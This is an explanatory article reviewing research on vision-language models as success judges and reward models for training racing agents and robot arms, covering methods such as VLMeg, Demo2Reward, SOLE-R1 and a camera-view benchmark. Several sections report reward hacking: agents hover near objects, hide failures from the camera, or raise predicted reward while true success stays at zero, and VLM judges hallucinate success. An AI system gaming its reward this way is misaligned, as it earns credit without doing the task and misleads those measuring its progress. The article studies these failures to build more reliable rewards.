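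The choice of model, the number of frames in each query, their resolution and the batching of questions all affected the quality of the labels and the number of tokens, the units in which providers measure and charge for input. A sequence of frames can show movement that a still image can't, but each extra frame adds tokens. Batching means asking several questions in one query, so three questions can share one set of images. The researchers found that mixing gave a better compromise between cost and quality. Using more tokens didn't guarantee good labels. In the Wreckfest test, Nemotron used about four times as many tokens as Qwen but was far worse at judging mid-road before mixing.

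Automatic prompt optimisation, in which a program searches for a better wording of the question, gave less consistent gains. It has worked better for robots. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) had one vision-language model rewrite another's instructions and tested each version on a few labelled demonstrations. The score was the share of unfinished clips the model correctly rejected, plus 0.01 times the share of successes it accepted. The rewritten instructions led to better robot policies across a range of simulated tasks. But the search could get stuck on an instruction that made the model reject everything, so they restarted it several times and kept the best result. A search that rewards accuracy could get stuck in a similar way on the racing footage, because barrier hits are rare and "no hit" is nearly always correct.

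Some labels may be missing because commercial models' content filters can block violent scenes, which the researchers say include car accidents. A filter that blocks crashes would remove the frames that the barrier question is about. Some providers' terms also forbid using a model's output to train other AI systems.

### The requested style fades along the track

The trained agent responded to the requested returns, but the requested behaviour faded in the second part of the track. The researchers attribute this to drift away from the training data. Small steering errors can build up, as in imitation learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as a limit of return-conditioned agents, even those that predict the recorded actions well.

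Drift is a plausible explanation, but the second part of the track might also be harder, or the recording might contain fewer examples of the requested style there. Starting the agent halfway round, in a position taken from the human recording, could test this. If it then drove in the requested style, drift would be the likely cause. If the style was weak immediately, the cause would be that part of the track or the data for it.

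The researchers propose labelling the agent's own driving and training on it, as in DAgger. They did not run this second round, so this work provides no evidence on whether it would restore the requested style.

The proposal also differs from DAgger, whose expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reaches. A vision-language model answering the three questions only scores what the agent did. The new labels would show the agent what its actions lead to in the second part of the track. If some of its runs recover and others end against the barrier, that is enough for the agent to learn which actions went with which outcome. If every run goes wrong in the same way, the labels contain no example of a recovery, and someone would have to drive one.

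New footage from a car that has drifted off the racing line would probably contain more barrier hits than the human recording, which would reduce the class imbalance. The second round would still miss a two-frame scrape that falls between two labelled frames, or a gap that disappears when the image is shrunk. It would need a shorter labelling interval to catch the scrape and larger images to show the gap.

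## Judging success from one frame of a robot arm

The annotators of the racing footage had to catch events that last a fraction of a second. Many robot tasks look easier to label because success leaves a visible result, such as a closed drawer or a nut on a peg. One image can then be enough for a correct label, but experiments in Meta-World, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, show that much depends on which image the annotator receives.

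### Finding the frame to judge

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, present VLMeg, a method that uses a vision-language model to judge success at most once per episode (one attempt at the task). Before training, the researchers adapt a video-generation model to the task using three to five recordings of successful attempts. At the start of each episode, the video-generation model takes the real first image and produces a video in which the robot succeeds from there. The later frames of that video serve as references for what success would look like in the current scene.

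During the episode, a small network turns each camera image and each reference frame into a vector. If E(o_t) is the vector for the image at step t and E(v_i) the vector for reference frame i, the image's score is its best match with any reference:

s_t = max_i cos(E(o_t), E(v_i)).

If no image scores at least 0.95, the method sets the success reward to 0 without querying the vision-language model, GPT-5.5 with fixed weights. Otherwise, it waits for the episode to end and picks the highest-scoring image. GPT-5.5 then receives this image, the first image of the episode, the last frame of the generated video and the task description, and answers 1 for success or 0 for failure.

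Because successes are rare early in training, the agent also receives an exploration reward for following the generated video. Its reward at each step is r_t = r_expl,t + 10R, where R is the verdict on the whole episode. An arm can receive the exploration reward by copying the motion in the video without moving the object, so only R distinguishes success from imitation. When R had a weight of 1 instead of 10, the exploration reward dominated and the agent learned a faucet task poorly.

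Agents trained from scratch with VLMeg outperformed agents trained with five other vision-language rewards on all 12 Meta-World tasks. VLMeg also did better than RoboReward, a vision-language model fine-tuned to score robot videos, on three tasks with a real arm, though a person could step in to guide the robot during training. On the four tasks where Liu and colleagues compared annotators, GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 led to much better agents than Cosmos-Reason2-8B, a smaller open model.

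Judging an episode by its best-matching frame can produce a false positive when the result has to last. If a door closes and then swings open again, the selected frame may show it closed, so a model that reads the frame correctly will wrongly label the episode a success.

### Unusual poses and hidden objects

In the first of two small tests that explain the design, the researchers collected 20 images from a faucet task. Ten showed successes, and ten showed the arm in nearly the same pose with the faucet untouched. GPT-5.5 labelled 42% of the images correctly without reference frames and 100% with them. (Since 42% of 20 is 8.4, the lower figure is presumably an average over repeated queries.) The reference frames probably helped because a description such as "close the valve" doesn't specify the angle at which the handle counts as closed, whereas two pictures of the same faucet before and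 after do.

For the second test, the researchers added ten successes and ten failures in which the arm's pose differed clearly from the reference.

| Arm pose | Successes recognised | Failures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Near the reference | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Far from the reference | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

In unusual poses, the model answered "success" for two of the ten successes and two of the ten failures. Its answers therefore did not help distinguish success from failure in this sample, even though it labelled 80% of the failures correctly. The perfect scores also have a wide margin of error, since a detector that is right 75% of the time would get ten out of ten in about 6% of such tests.

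The results also don't show why unusual poses confuse the model. Most of VLMeg's prompts include an instruction to ignore the arm's position, but the faucet prompts don't, so adding it might have removed some of the errors. The reference frame might also have contributed, because it shows the arm in one pose, and a success with the arm elsewhere looks different. Testing the unusual poses without a reference frame could check this, but the paper doesn't include that test.

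VLMeg searches the same episode for a better image instead of querying the model again about the same one, and its exploration reward draws the agent towards poses that the model can judge. However, an agent that finds a different way to turn the faucet may never come close enough to the reference to trigger a query, in which case it gets no success reward for completing the task.

None of the 40 images contains occlusion, so these tests cover only unfamiliar poses. Liu and colleagues also say that their choice of frame avoids images in which the arm blocks the view, but no ablation (a test with one component removed) isolates that benefit. The closest ablation queries the model on the last frame of every episode. On three tasks, the full method produced more accurate labels and better agents than this version, with fewer queries. But the full method also skips hopeless episodes and selects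 more familiar poses, either of which could explain the improvement. To isolate occlusion, a test would have to show the same moment from both a clear and a blocked view, much as benchmarks with a missing view do.

### Rising reward with no assembled nuts

An annotator that often reports success too early can ruin training. Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated arm to place a nut on a peg, using the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B to judge success at every step. Across five runs, the predicted reward rose while true success stayed at zero. The model gave rewards before the nut was on the peg, and the agent learned to get those rewards without completing the task.

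Their remedy, Demo2Reward, is the prompt search that gives a correct rejection 100 times the weight of a correct acceptance. It uses three demonstrations for each simulated task and ten for each real-robot task. A demonstration of T frames yields T clips (the first frame, the first two frames, and so on), each labelled by whether the task is complete by its end. The model that rewrites the instruction also receives examples that the annotator got wrong. Each search tries 100 proposals, and the researchers run ten searches per task.

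The table gives the percentage of clips that the annotator accepted as successes, before and after the search.

| Task | Finished clips, before | Finished clips, after | Unfinished clips, before | Unfinished clips, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 100 | 68.8 | 26.1 | 0 |
| Place a nut on a peg | 0.6 | 14.9 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0 | 41.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 33.3 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 0 |

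For the can, the score rose from 0.739 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.749 to 1 + 0.01 × 0.688 = 1.007, even though the new instruction misses nearly a third of the finished clips. For the square peg, the search eliminated a false-positive rate of only 1.4% but lost most of the correct acceptances in doing so.

The new instructions nevertheless led to better agents, including on the square peg. In these experiments, the annotator judged each episode once, at the end. On four Meta-World tasks, success rates were up to 40% higher than with the original instruction. On one of them, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, they approached the rates of agents trained on the true reward. Even agents trained on the true reward peaked at only about 60 to 80% across the four tasks. A real robot learning to put a lid on a pot did as well as one trained with a hand-written success check, but that was a single task with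 three runs.

The false-positive rates of zero in the last column may be too low, because the search selected the instructions on the same clips. All the unfinished clips also come from the early parts of successful demonstrations, so they show a nut on its way to the peg but not a nut dropped beside it, or any other failure that an agent might discover during training. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about the false-positive rate on the agent's own failures.

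Some of the instructions also fit the demonstrations too closely. One search for the box-closing task produced an instruction that counts an attempt as successful only if the robot has lifted the box off the table, which the task doesn't require. Another instruction describes a blue stick as red, because that matched how the annotator read the image. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instructions may stop working if the visual conditions change. Agents trained with different instructions for the box reached similar success rates, so the odd requirements did little harm in that setting.

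Demo2Reward chooses the instruction before training starts and doesn't change it afterwards. A natural extension would be to label clips of the agent's own failures and repeat the search. This would be a relabelling round that updates the prompt instead of a network's weights. The experiments don't test this.

### One frame, five frames or the whole video

By default, the annotator in Demo2Reward receives five evenly spaced frames. Gumbsch and colleagues compared this with using only the final frame and with using the full video, keeping the original instructions, on the box and mug tasks. Agents trained on labels from five frames did best on both tasks. The researchers suggest that a longer input makes labelling harder for the model, while a few informative frames make it more reliable. They measured the trained agents' success rather than the labels' accuracy, so the comparison doesn't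 show which labels changed.

An earlier project found a clear benefit from more frames. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), which later became *WorldGym*, tested robot policies inside a video-generation model and had GPT-4o judge whether each attempt succeeded. When GPT-4o was given only the first and last frames of videos from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, its accuracy ranged from 59% to 83% across four groups of tasks. It was 71% for the group that tests handling of different objects. With frames from throughout the video, GPT-4o recognised 95% of the successes in that group and produced very few false positives.

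Some of that gain may have come from the prompt rather than the extra frames, because Quevedo and colleagues changed both. The new prompt told GPT-4o to ignore what an object was if the low resolution made it hard to recognise. For example, if the task was to put a particular item in a basket, any item would count. This can stop GPT-4o from rejecting successful attempts because an object is blurry, but it can also cause false positives when the robot picks up the wrong object.

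The two findings are compatible. The "entire video" in WorldGym was a selection of frames, so its result supports using several frames rather than two, while Demo2Reward's supports using five rather than one or all of them. An extra frame helps if it contains evidence that the others lack, such as whether the gripper released the object. A redundant frame gives the model another image to interpret and another chance to mistake an intermediate pose for the outcome. The best number of frames depends on the model and the task, and a stronger annotator may handle a full video well.

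Five frames can also miss a brief event, as in the racing footage, because they are about 25 steps apart in a 100-step Meta-World episode. This doesn't matter if the event leaves a lasting result, but if the task depends on the event itself, the frames must include the moment it happens.

Whether reference images help also depends on the model. They brought GPT-5.5 to 100% on the faucet images, but adding a ten-frame demonstration to Qwen3-VL-8B's prompt led to worse agents. The references differed too, since VLMeg gave GPT-5.5, the stronger model, only two images, both matched to the current scene. The demonstration tripled the number of images Qwen received and could come from an episode with the objects in other positions.

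### Why a false success costs more than a missed one

Demo2Reward's preference for rejection makes sense because the two kinds of error affect training differently. Suppose a certain behaviour completes the task with probability p. The annotator accepts a share a of its successes and a share f of its failures. The average reward per episode is then

pa + (1 − p)f = f + p(a − f).

If a is larger than f and both are the same for all behaviour, doing the task more often always raises the reward. Missed successes lower a and make learning slower, but the agent still gets more reward for improving. On the nut demonstrations before the search, however, a was 0.006 and f was 0.053. If the same rates applied to the agent's episodes, the agent would get less reward as it got better at the task.

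In practice f varies, because some failures look more like success than others, and the agent can exploit this. Suppose that early in training a real attempt at moving the can succeeds 5% of the time. If the annotator accepts 68.8% of successes, as it does with the optimised instruction, and rejects every failed attempt, the average reward for trying is 0.05 × 0.688 = 0.034. A useless pose that the annotator accepts one time in ten gets an average reward of 0.1, so the agent learns the pose. Missing more successes can reduce the 0.034, but the useless pose gets reward only through false positives.

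Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, compared the effects of missing and false rewards on agents playing games. They built a correct reward from the game's internal information, then damaged it in one of two ways. One version withheld the reward for a share of the subgoals that the agent reached. The other added one-time rewards in the same share of irrelevant states. The false rewards hurt the agents more, although each was only a tenth the size of a real one.

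The paper's theory treats the learned reward as an estimate h(s) of a state's value, the discounted reward that the best policy would collect from that state. If the reward for reaching the goal is 1 and γ is 0.99, a state 200 steps from the goal has a value of 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.13. A false sign of progress that makes the goal seem only 50 steps away raises the estimate to 0.61, which gives the agent a reason to go there. A missed success lowers the estimate. The paper's analysis puts an upper limit on the error from these estimates if they never exceed the true values, and even one false positive can break that condition. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that every false positive does more damage than any number of missed successes.

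Actual learned rewards did badly in the same games. Huang and colleagues used CLIP and its video counterpart, X-CLIP, to reward agents. In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs. Averaged over three games, agents with one such reward model scored 49% below agents that earned a bonus only for exploring new situations, and agents with another scored 41% below. Agents with neither type of extra reward scored 28% below, so the learned rewards were worse than no extra reward.

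Their remedy, BiMI, has two parts. The first replaces the continuous similarity score with a single reward of 1 when the match between behaviour and instruction passes a strict threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that about 90% of known correct matches pass. This limits missed successes but not false positives, which depend on how closely the agent's failures resemble real successes.

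The second part reduces rewards that arrive suspiciously often. For an instruction l, the reward becomes

max(1[match passes the threshold] − p(l), 0),

where the bracket equals 1 if the match passes and 0 if it doesn't, and p(l) is the instruction's share of all detections under the previous version of the policy. If "climb the ladder" accounts for 60% of detections, the reward for it falls to 0.4.

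With one of the two reward models, BiMI raised the average score from 12.4 to 37.5 in the maze game Minigrid and from 0.142 to 0.162 in Montezuma's Revenge. Adding the exploration bonus raised the scores to 57.7 and 0.267. In the survival game Crafter, the threshold alone raised the score from 9.4 to 10.7, but adding the frequency penalty lowered it to 7.95. Players must eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and the penalty reduced the reward for doing so. Although p(l) comes from the agent's recent behaviour, it only measures how often the model detects something. Without new labels, the method can't distinguish a mistake that the agent exploits from a useful action it has to repeat.

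## Robots trained from scratch on a vision-language model's scores

VLMeg's agents received an exploration reward as well as the annotator's verdicts. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot can learn without that extra reward. Its policies start with random actions, and their only reward is a vision-language model's progress score at each step. The researchers don't update this model while an agent trains, so it is both the annotator and a frozen reward.

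The model, SOLE-R1 (short for Self-Observing LEarner), is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B, the annotator that gave rewards too early in the nut task.

### From images to a reward

At step t, the model receives

x_t = [g, o₀; o_{t−K+1}, …, o_t; p_{t−1}],

where g is the goal in words, o₀ the first image of the episode, o_{t−K+1} to o_t the latest K images, and p_{t−1} the model's own previous score. In the experiments, one composite picture shows the first, previous and current moments side by side, each from an external camera and a camera on the robot's wrist. The model writes a short explanation of what has changed, then gives a whole number p_t between −100 and 100. The reward is

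r_t = ψ clip(p_t, −c, c),

where clip cuts off scores beyond ±c and ψ sets the scale. If the robot acts more often than the model scores it, the system interpolates the rewards in between.

The previous score gives the model a little memory, which can help when the current image doesn't show clearly what happened earlier. But an error in that score can also carry over into the next one. To limit this, the researchers left the previous score out of 30% of the training examples.

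The agent is rewarded at each step for its current score rather than for any increase, so holding a pose that scores 40 earns the same reward at every step. Potential-based shaping, which rewards roughly the change in score, would give zero or slightly negative reward for holding still. Schroeder and colleagues tried shaping and found the plain score sufficient.

### Making failures to train on

An agent that starts with random actions fails in many ways that a skilled demonstration never shows. The researchers therefore manufactured failures from demonstrations.

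In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, bursts of random actions were inserted into successful demonstrations. After a burst, the attempt either ended or rejoined the demonstration at a later point. For pick-and-place tasks, the failures are split equally among seven stages, from never approaching the object to placing it, so the model is also shown objects dropped after a good grasp.

The simulator supplied the labels. For each moment, the researchers combined the distance from gripper to object, d₁, with the distance from object to goal, d₂:

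y_t = (1 − β)d₁ + βd₂, and progress v_t = (max y − y_t) / (max y − min y).

Suppose β is 0.5, the gripper starts 40 cm from the object, and the object starts 60 cm from its goal. Then y starts at 50 and ends at 0. When the gripper has carried the object to 30 cm from the goal, y is 15 and progress is 0.7. If the object then drops and the gripper drifts 20 cm away from it, y rises to 25 and progress falls to 0.5. The paper describes the rescaling as per trajectory. If each trajectory were rescaled by its own limits, even a failed attempt would reach a progress of 1 at its best moment, so the limits presumably come from the original demonstration.

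Real recordings have no simulator to measure distances, so the researchers labelled each frame by elapsed time, giving frame t of a T-frame demonstration the label (t − 1)/(T − 1). They also played randomly chosen stretches backwards. In a recording of 101 frames, frame 61 is labelled 0.6. If the video then runs backwards to frame 41, the label falls to 0.4, which trains the model to recognise lost progress.

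The roughly 41,000 simulated and real videos yielded 1.2 million labelled explanations, which Schroeder and colleagues mixed with general exercises in spatial reasoning and image comparison. They first trained the model to imitate the explanations and scores. Because the score is only a small part of each written answer, they then used reinforcement learning to make it more accurate. In all four simulated benchmarks, robots trained on the model's scores were more successful when this second stage was included.

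### Results on 40 tasks

The 40 tasks came from the benchmarks RoboSuite, ManiSkill, Meta-World and LIBERO, plus six tasks with a real arm. The policy's inputs were the two camera views and the robot's readings of its own position. On the real arm, these readings were the gripper's location and how far it was open. The policy received no demonstrations or success labels.

Agents reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1's scores, 7 with GPT-5's and 5 with Gemini's. In the February 2026 version of the paper, Schroeder and colleagues label the Gemini results as the best of Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's model for robotics, so agents trained on Gemini-3-Pro's scores alone reached 50% on at most five tasks. Specialised reward models that score videos without written reasoning had almost no success outside Meta-World, where three of them passed 40% on four tasks.

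The gap is large, but each real-robot result comes from one training run and typically ten test episodes, while the simulated results average three runs. A policy with a true success rate of 35% would succeed in at least five of ten episodes about a quarter of the time. An episode counts as a success if the goal condition holds at any moment, so lifting a can and then dropping it is enough.

Some of the "unseen" tasks were the same kinds of task that SOLE-R1 was trained on. Its training included drawers, doors and microwave buttons in RoboCasa, and the test included drawers, doors and buttons in other simulators. Sliding a puck into a net was less like anything in training, and so were several of the robots.

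GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro also received less visual input than SOLE-R1, with only the external view at the previous and current steps. This setting worked best for them in a preliminary test on ten simple Meta-World tasks, where adding wrist views or a longer history lowered success. On the real robot, their outputs sometimes described several robots when the input was a composite image. They took eight to nine seconds per frame, compared with one second for SOLE-R1, so they scored only half of the frames on the real robot. Because wrist views made the general models worse, the wrist camera alone can't explain SOLE-R1's advantage, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training either. Newer general models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, and the counts are a poor guide to how the newer models would perform.

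One real-robot task may also have had a second reward. The February version mentions a small bonus for gripper height, at most 0.1, to stop the arm from dragging the can across the table, but the May version doesn't.

### Telling reward hacking from a weak signal

An agent with a success rate of zero may have learned to fool the reward model, or it may never have received enough useful reward to learn anything. Schroeder and colleagues distinguish these cases by plotting *perceived success* against *true success* for each task. Perceived success is the highest progress score the model gives during an episode, averaged over episodes of the final policy. True success is the highest true reward during an episode, averaged in the same way.

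High perceived success with low true success indicates reward hacking. When both are low, the researchers call the failure *signal-limited*, meaning the scores were too flat or noisy to guide the agent. GPT-5 and the Gemini models mostly failed through reward hacking. In one example, GPT-5 gave a score of 100% because it judged a cabinet drawer fully open, although the policy had little true success. SOLE-R1's failures were mostly signal-limited. Agents trained on its scores hovered near an object, tapped a handle repeatedly or grasped again and again without moving anything, while the scores stayed low.

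The test is simple and useful wherever a simulator can measure true success, but both categories can include cases that don't quite fit their names. A model that scored every image 100 would produce high perceived success even if the agent had learned nothing. The results show that the agent found the error through training only if the perceived score rises during training while true success doesn't, as happened with the nut and the peg.

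The maximum score can also mislead, because the agent is trained on the rewards from every step. If the model gives one false score of 100 in a 20-step episode and 10 at every other step, perceived success is 100 and the scores add up to 290. If it instead gives 60 at every step to a useless pose, perceived success is 60 but the scores add up to 1,200. The second policy collects far more undeserved reward, yet it looks less like reward hacking on the plot.

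A signal-limited failure can also come from the task, since some tasks are hard to learn from random actions even with a perfect reward. An agent trained on the true reward would show which tasks these are, but the baselines don't include one. In many of SOLE-R1's signal-limited failures, the correlation between predicted and true rewards along each attempt was low, which suggests that the scores are at least part of the problem.

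### What the models got wrong

Schroeder and colleagues manually reviewed 100 rollouts (recorded attempts) from simulated and real experiments across all methods and gave each failure one main cause. Each column of the table covers one model that supplied scores, and the figures are percentages of that model's errors.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
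| Missed a brief contact or change of state | 34 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
| Object's state ambiguous under partial observability | 29 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Relied on appearances that usually go with success | 15 | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| Hallucinated success | 9 | 42 | 38 | 35 |
| Other | 13 | 15 | 12 | 10 |

These percentages are shares of each model's mistakes, not error rates, so a model that rarely hallucinates success will have larger shares of every other mistake. If GPT-5 stopped hallucinating success and made all its other mistakes as before, its share for brief events would rise from 14% to 24%. SOLE-R1's 34% therefore does not mean that it missed more brief events than GPT-5, or that it missed a third of them.

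The paper doesn't give the number of failures in each column. If the 100 rollouts were split evenly among the four models, with one failure per rollout, every percentage would be a multiple of 4, but most aren't. The researchers who proposed the new model also judged its errors, and they don't mention a second rater or hiding which model had produced the scores. The difference between 9% and 35 to 42% for hallucinated success is large and agrees with the perceived-success plot, but differences of a few points mean little.

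The vision-language model misses brief events for the same reasons as in the racing footage. A latch can release between two scored frames, or flipping a switch can change only a few pixels. The agent then gets no reward for real progress.

The row for partial observability is harder to interpret, because the category depends on how the model responds to the missing evidence. When the gripper hides the object, SOLE-R1 tends to give a low score, and the failure counts as an ambiguous state. The general models often took occlusion for lifting, or closeness for a grasp, and the researchers count this as hallucinated success. So occlusion contributes to both rows, and 29% against 11% doesn't show which model suffered more from it. (In a later benchmark by Liang and colleagues, SOLE-R1's average F1 for rising and falling progress was nearly the same with sufficient views, 0.494, as with reduced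 ones, 0.498.)

OpenAI's human evaluators made the same mistake in 2017, when they credited a robot hand with grasping an object that it was only in front of. SOLE-R1 scores cautiously, so it avoids rewarding that trick. But near misses are often steps toward a real grasp, and low scores for them do little to reinforce further attempts.

The Gemini models' prompt included a warning that the previous score might be wrong and a request for a conservative estimate when in doubt, but hallucinated success was still their most common error. GPT-5's prompt had no such warning, which may explain some of the difference between it and the Gemini models.

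### Training without the failed attempts

In ablations, Schroeder and colleagues removed one part of SOLE-R1's training at a time and repeated the robot experiments. They plot the effects on perceived and true success but give no table of how many failures changed from one type to the other.

Without the written reasoning, the model's scores became flatter and noisier, and more failures were signal-limited. The scores often changed too little in response to small but decisive events, such as the fingers closing on an object. Schroeder and colleagues think that having to describe each change makes the model attend to it.

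Reward hacking increased substantially when the model was trained without the failed attempts, using only near-expert videos, including the ones with stretches played backwards. Agents learned to hover near the target, line up with it or hide the failure from the camera, and the model scored this as progress. The failures were generally less extreme than with GPT-5 and Gemini.

Reversed videos teach the model that scores can fall, but they weren't enough because every frame in them still comes from a successful attempt. Neither the original videos nor the reversed ones show a hand closing beside a cup and rising empty, or a cup that has rolled away. Random actions produce such states. Without examples of these states, the model has to extrapolate from demonstrations in which a gripper close to a handle is nearly always about to pull it, so it treats closeness alone as progress.

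This is good evidence that missing states in the training data cause false positives, and that adding them helps. The failures with random actions all came from the RoboCasa simulator, so their benefit carried over to tasks outside it. Increasing the number of task types in the progress data from one to seven, with the same number of training steps, also helped: agents could learn more tasks from the resulting model's scores.

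All the failures were in the training data before any agent started to learn, and the model stayed frozen afterwards, so this isn't evidence about a second round of labelling. The failures also came from random actions, whereas an agent in training finds the particular failures that score well. A behaviour that takes thousands of rewarded steps to perfect, such as holding the gripper exactly where it hides the gap, is unlikely to turn up in a burst of random actions.

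The source of the labels matters as much as the timing. The simulator measured the distances for SOLE-R1's failed attempts, so the model learned from correct labels for states it would have misjudged. A second round in which SOLE-R1 did the labelling itself would lack those correct labels.

General spatial training also protected against reward hacking. Without it, agents solved fewer tasks. The model became more sensitive to changes in camera and texture, and could again score a partly hidden object as grasped.

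Schroeder and colleagues say that SOLE-R1 is still limited by the quality and coverage of its progress data. Its scores can be flat, noisy or wrong when the evidence is brief, hidden or ambiguous, and agents can still exploit errors in unfamiliar states. Schroeder and colleagues advise against relying on it for safety on physical robots, which need separate constraints, monitoring and validation.

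## A benchmark that hides the decisive camera view

When SOLE-R1 misjudged an attempt, its developers had to work out afterwards whether the camera view had caused the error. In November 2026, Liang and colleagues published RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark that labels every view in advance. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, with five types of robot and up to three cameras. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures occurred naturally rather than being staged.

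The researchers tested 27 evaluators, or models that score an agent's behaviour: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models, and one model that returns probabilities for fixed answers. Many of the videos repeat an attempt, either from another camera or with a narrower instruction to judge it against, so they are not all independent. Liang and colleagues describe 73 attempts as over a third of the total, so there are fewer than 220 separate attempts.

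### Separate labels for the task and the view

For each task, the researchers listed the conditions that earn credit and the rules for losing it. Credit for a placement that has to last is removed if the placement is undone, while credit for a required action remains after the robot moves on. A model proposed events, and annotators checked them against the video and added any it had missed. A program then turned the events into a task-state score over time.

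In one video, a robot putting books back knocks the shelf and a book it had already shelved off the table after 19.6 seconds. The task-state score drops to 0. A second score, which only accumulates credit for completed actions, ends at 0.25.

The task-state score is based on whichever cameras show the decisive conditions. Each video also has a label for whether it is enough on its own to judge the task, with 715 labelled sufficient, 374 partial and 28 insufficient. If a wrist camera misses a placement, the placement still counts towards the score, but the wrist video gets a lower label.

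Four test suites separate real success from things that usually accompany it. The *Action–Effect* suite has motions that look right but achieve nothing. In one attempt, a robot goes through the motion of watering a plant without watering it, and only three of the nine evaluators whose scores the paper plots lowered their score afterwards.

In the *Semantic/Ordered Constraint* suite, the robot may handle the objects well but break the instruction. In one case, it releases a product into the wrong basket. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the robot's score to full progress, and only VLAC-Cut, a reward model trained on videos that include failures and recoveries, gave a final score near zero.

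The *Persistence/Reversal* suite tests whether a model lowers its score when a result is undone. In one attempt, a robot fails three times before two flowers stay in a vase, and the correct final score is 0.5. Two versions of Robo-Dopamine, which scores the change between two moments, lowered their scores at each failure and ended near 0.5. VLAC-Cut had been right about the basket, but here its score kept rising through every failure.

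The *Visibility* suite shows attempts from a worse camera angle. In one example, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. The front camera shows every step, but the wrist camera faces the front of the drawer and misses the placement. Claude Opus 5.5's final estimate was 1.00 with the front view and 0.04 with the wrist view, so the missing evidence caused an underestimate in this case.

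### Scoring rises and falls

The main test measures whether an evaluator gets the direction of change right from one second to the next. It uses 17,381 one-second steps in which the task-state score changes, 1,702 of them falls. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for detecting rises and detecting falls. A prediction of "no change" counts as a miss.

A program that always answers "rising" would score higher than half of the 18 specialised reward models tested with a single view. It finds every rise and is right 90.2% of the time, so its F1 for rises is 2 × 0.902 / 1.902 = 0.948. Its F1 for falls is 0, which makes the average 0.474. A coin toss would score about 0.40. The best single-view score of any evaluator was 0.632, for GPT-6.1 Sol.

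Part of the difficulty comes from the labelling program, which gives provisional credit during an attempt and withdraws it if the attempt fails. These withdrawals account for 863 of the 1,702 falls. An evaluator that gives no credit until the outcome is clear has none to withdraw, so it misses these falls even if it never scored the attempt as a success.

### The effect of a worse view

To measure the effect of missing evidence, Liang and colleagues paired 347 videos that had a partial or insufficient view with a sufficient view of the same attempt. They scored both views on the same steps against the same task-state label. Macro-F1 was lower on the partial or insufficient view for 24 of 26 evaluators, and by at least 0.04 for 15 of them.

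| Evaluator | Sufficient view | Reduced view |
|---|---|---|
| RynnValue-8B | 0.570 | 0.441 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.466 | 0.337 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.551 | 0.511 |
| SOLE-R1-8B | 0.494 | 0.498 |
| LRM-8B | 0.158 | 0.215 |

The drops look small, but if the "always rising" program also scores about 0.474 on these videos, Robometer lost half of its lead over it. SOLE-R1's score hardly changed, but it had little lead over the program even with a good view.

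All but six of the reduced views are partial, so the test mostly measures the effect of losing only some of the evidence. Changing the camera also changes the angle, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliar images, as in the CLIP experiments with the kneeling humanoid.

### When extra cameras help

Adding camera views helped evaluators that have a separate input for each view, as it should if missing evidence is the problem. On videos with three cameras, four versions of Robo-Dopamine gained 0.072 to 0.101 in Macro-F1, and SOLE-R1 gained 0.048. When the main camera had a reduced view, adding the other views raised all five evaluators above the scores they got from a single sufficient view. Robo-Dopamine's gain is partly an artefact, because it takes three images and the single-view test gave it the same image three times.

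GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 0.635 to 0.727 when it compared pairs of moments using three synchronised views, and its F1 for falls rose from 0.348 to 0.514. It also beat a majority vote over its own three single-view answers by 0.048, so it was combining evidence across the views. But it gained almost as much (0.086) on clips where each view was already sufficient on its own, so extra cameras do more than reveal hidden objects.

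Flora-Rewarder, which receives the views as tiles in one picture, did not benefit. Its score fell by 0.010, which is within the margin of error. It lost accuracy when the main view was already sufficient and gained accuracy on the 28 insufficient views. Tiling may leave too few pixels for each view. All four general-purpose models in this comparison also did worse with joint input than with a majority vote when they rated a whole sequence of frames at once.

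The choice of main camera also affects the evaluators' answers. In a small test on 18 clips, swapping the main camera changed more answers than rerunning the same input did, and this held for all seven evaluators.

These results suggest that adding a camera in the relabelling round is more useful than querying the annotator again about the same view. However, the researchers did not train any agents on the labels, so the results only concern label accuracy.

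### Missed setbacks

The general-purpose models answered two kinds of query. In pair queries, a model received two neighbouring frames and had to choose whether progress had risen or fallen. In sequence queries, it received all the frames in order and gave each a completion score from 0 to 100. The table shows how well three of the models detected falls, in per cent.

| Model | Precision, pairs | Recall, pairs | Precision, sequence | Recall, sequence |
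|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32.6 | 35.5 | 73.6 | 24.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.4 | 33.1 | 69.7 | 23.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.7 | 38.4 | 68.8 | 19.6 |

All seven models found more falls with pairs than with sequences, but they also reported many that weren't real. With sequences, a reported fall was more likely to be real, but the models missed at least three quarters of the falls. An agent trained on the pair answers would often lose reward when it made real progress, while one trained on the sequence answers would keep its reward after most setbacks. The cause of the difference isn't clear, because sequence queries both provide more context and allow a model to leave the score unchanged.

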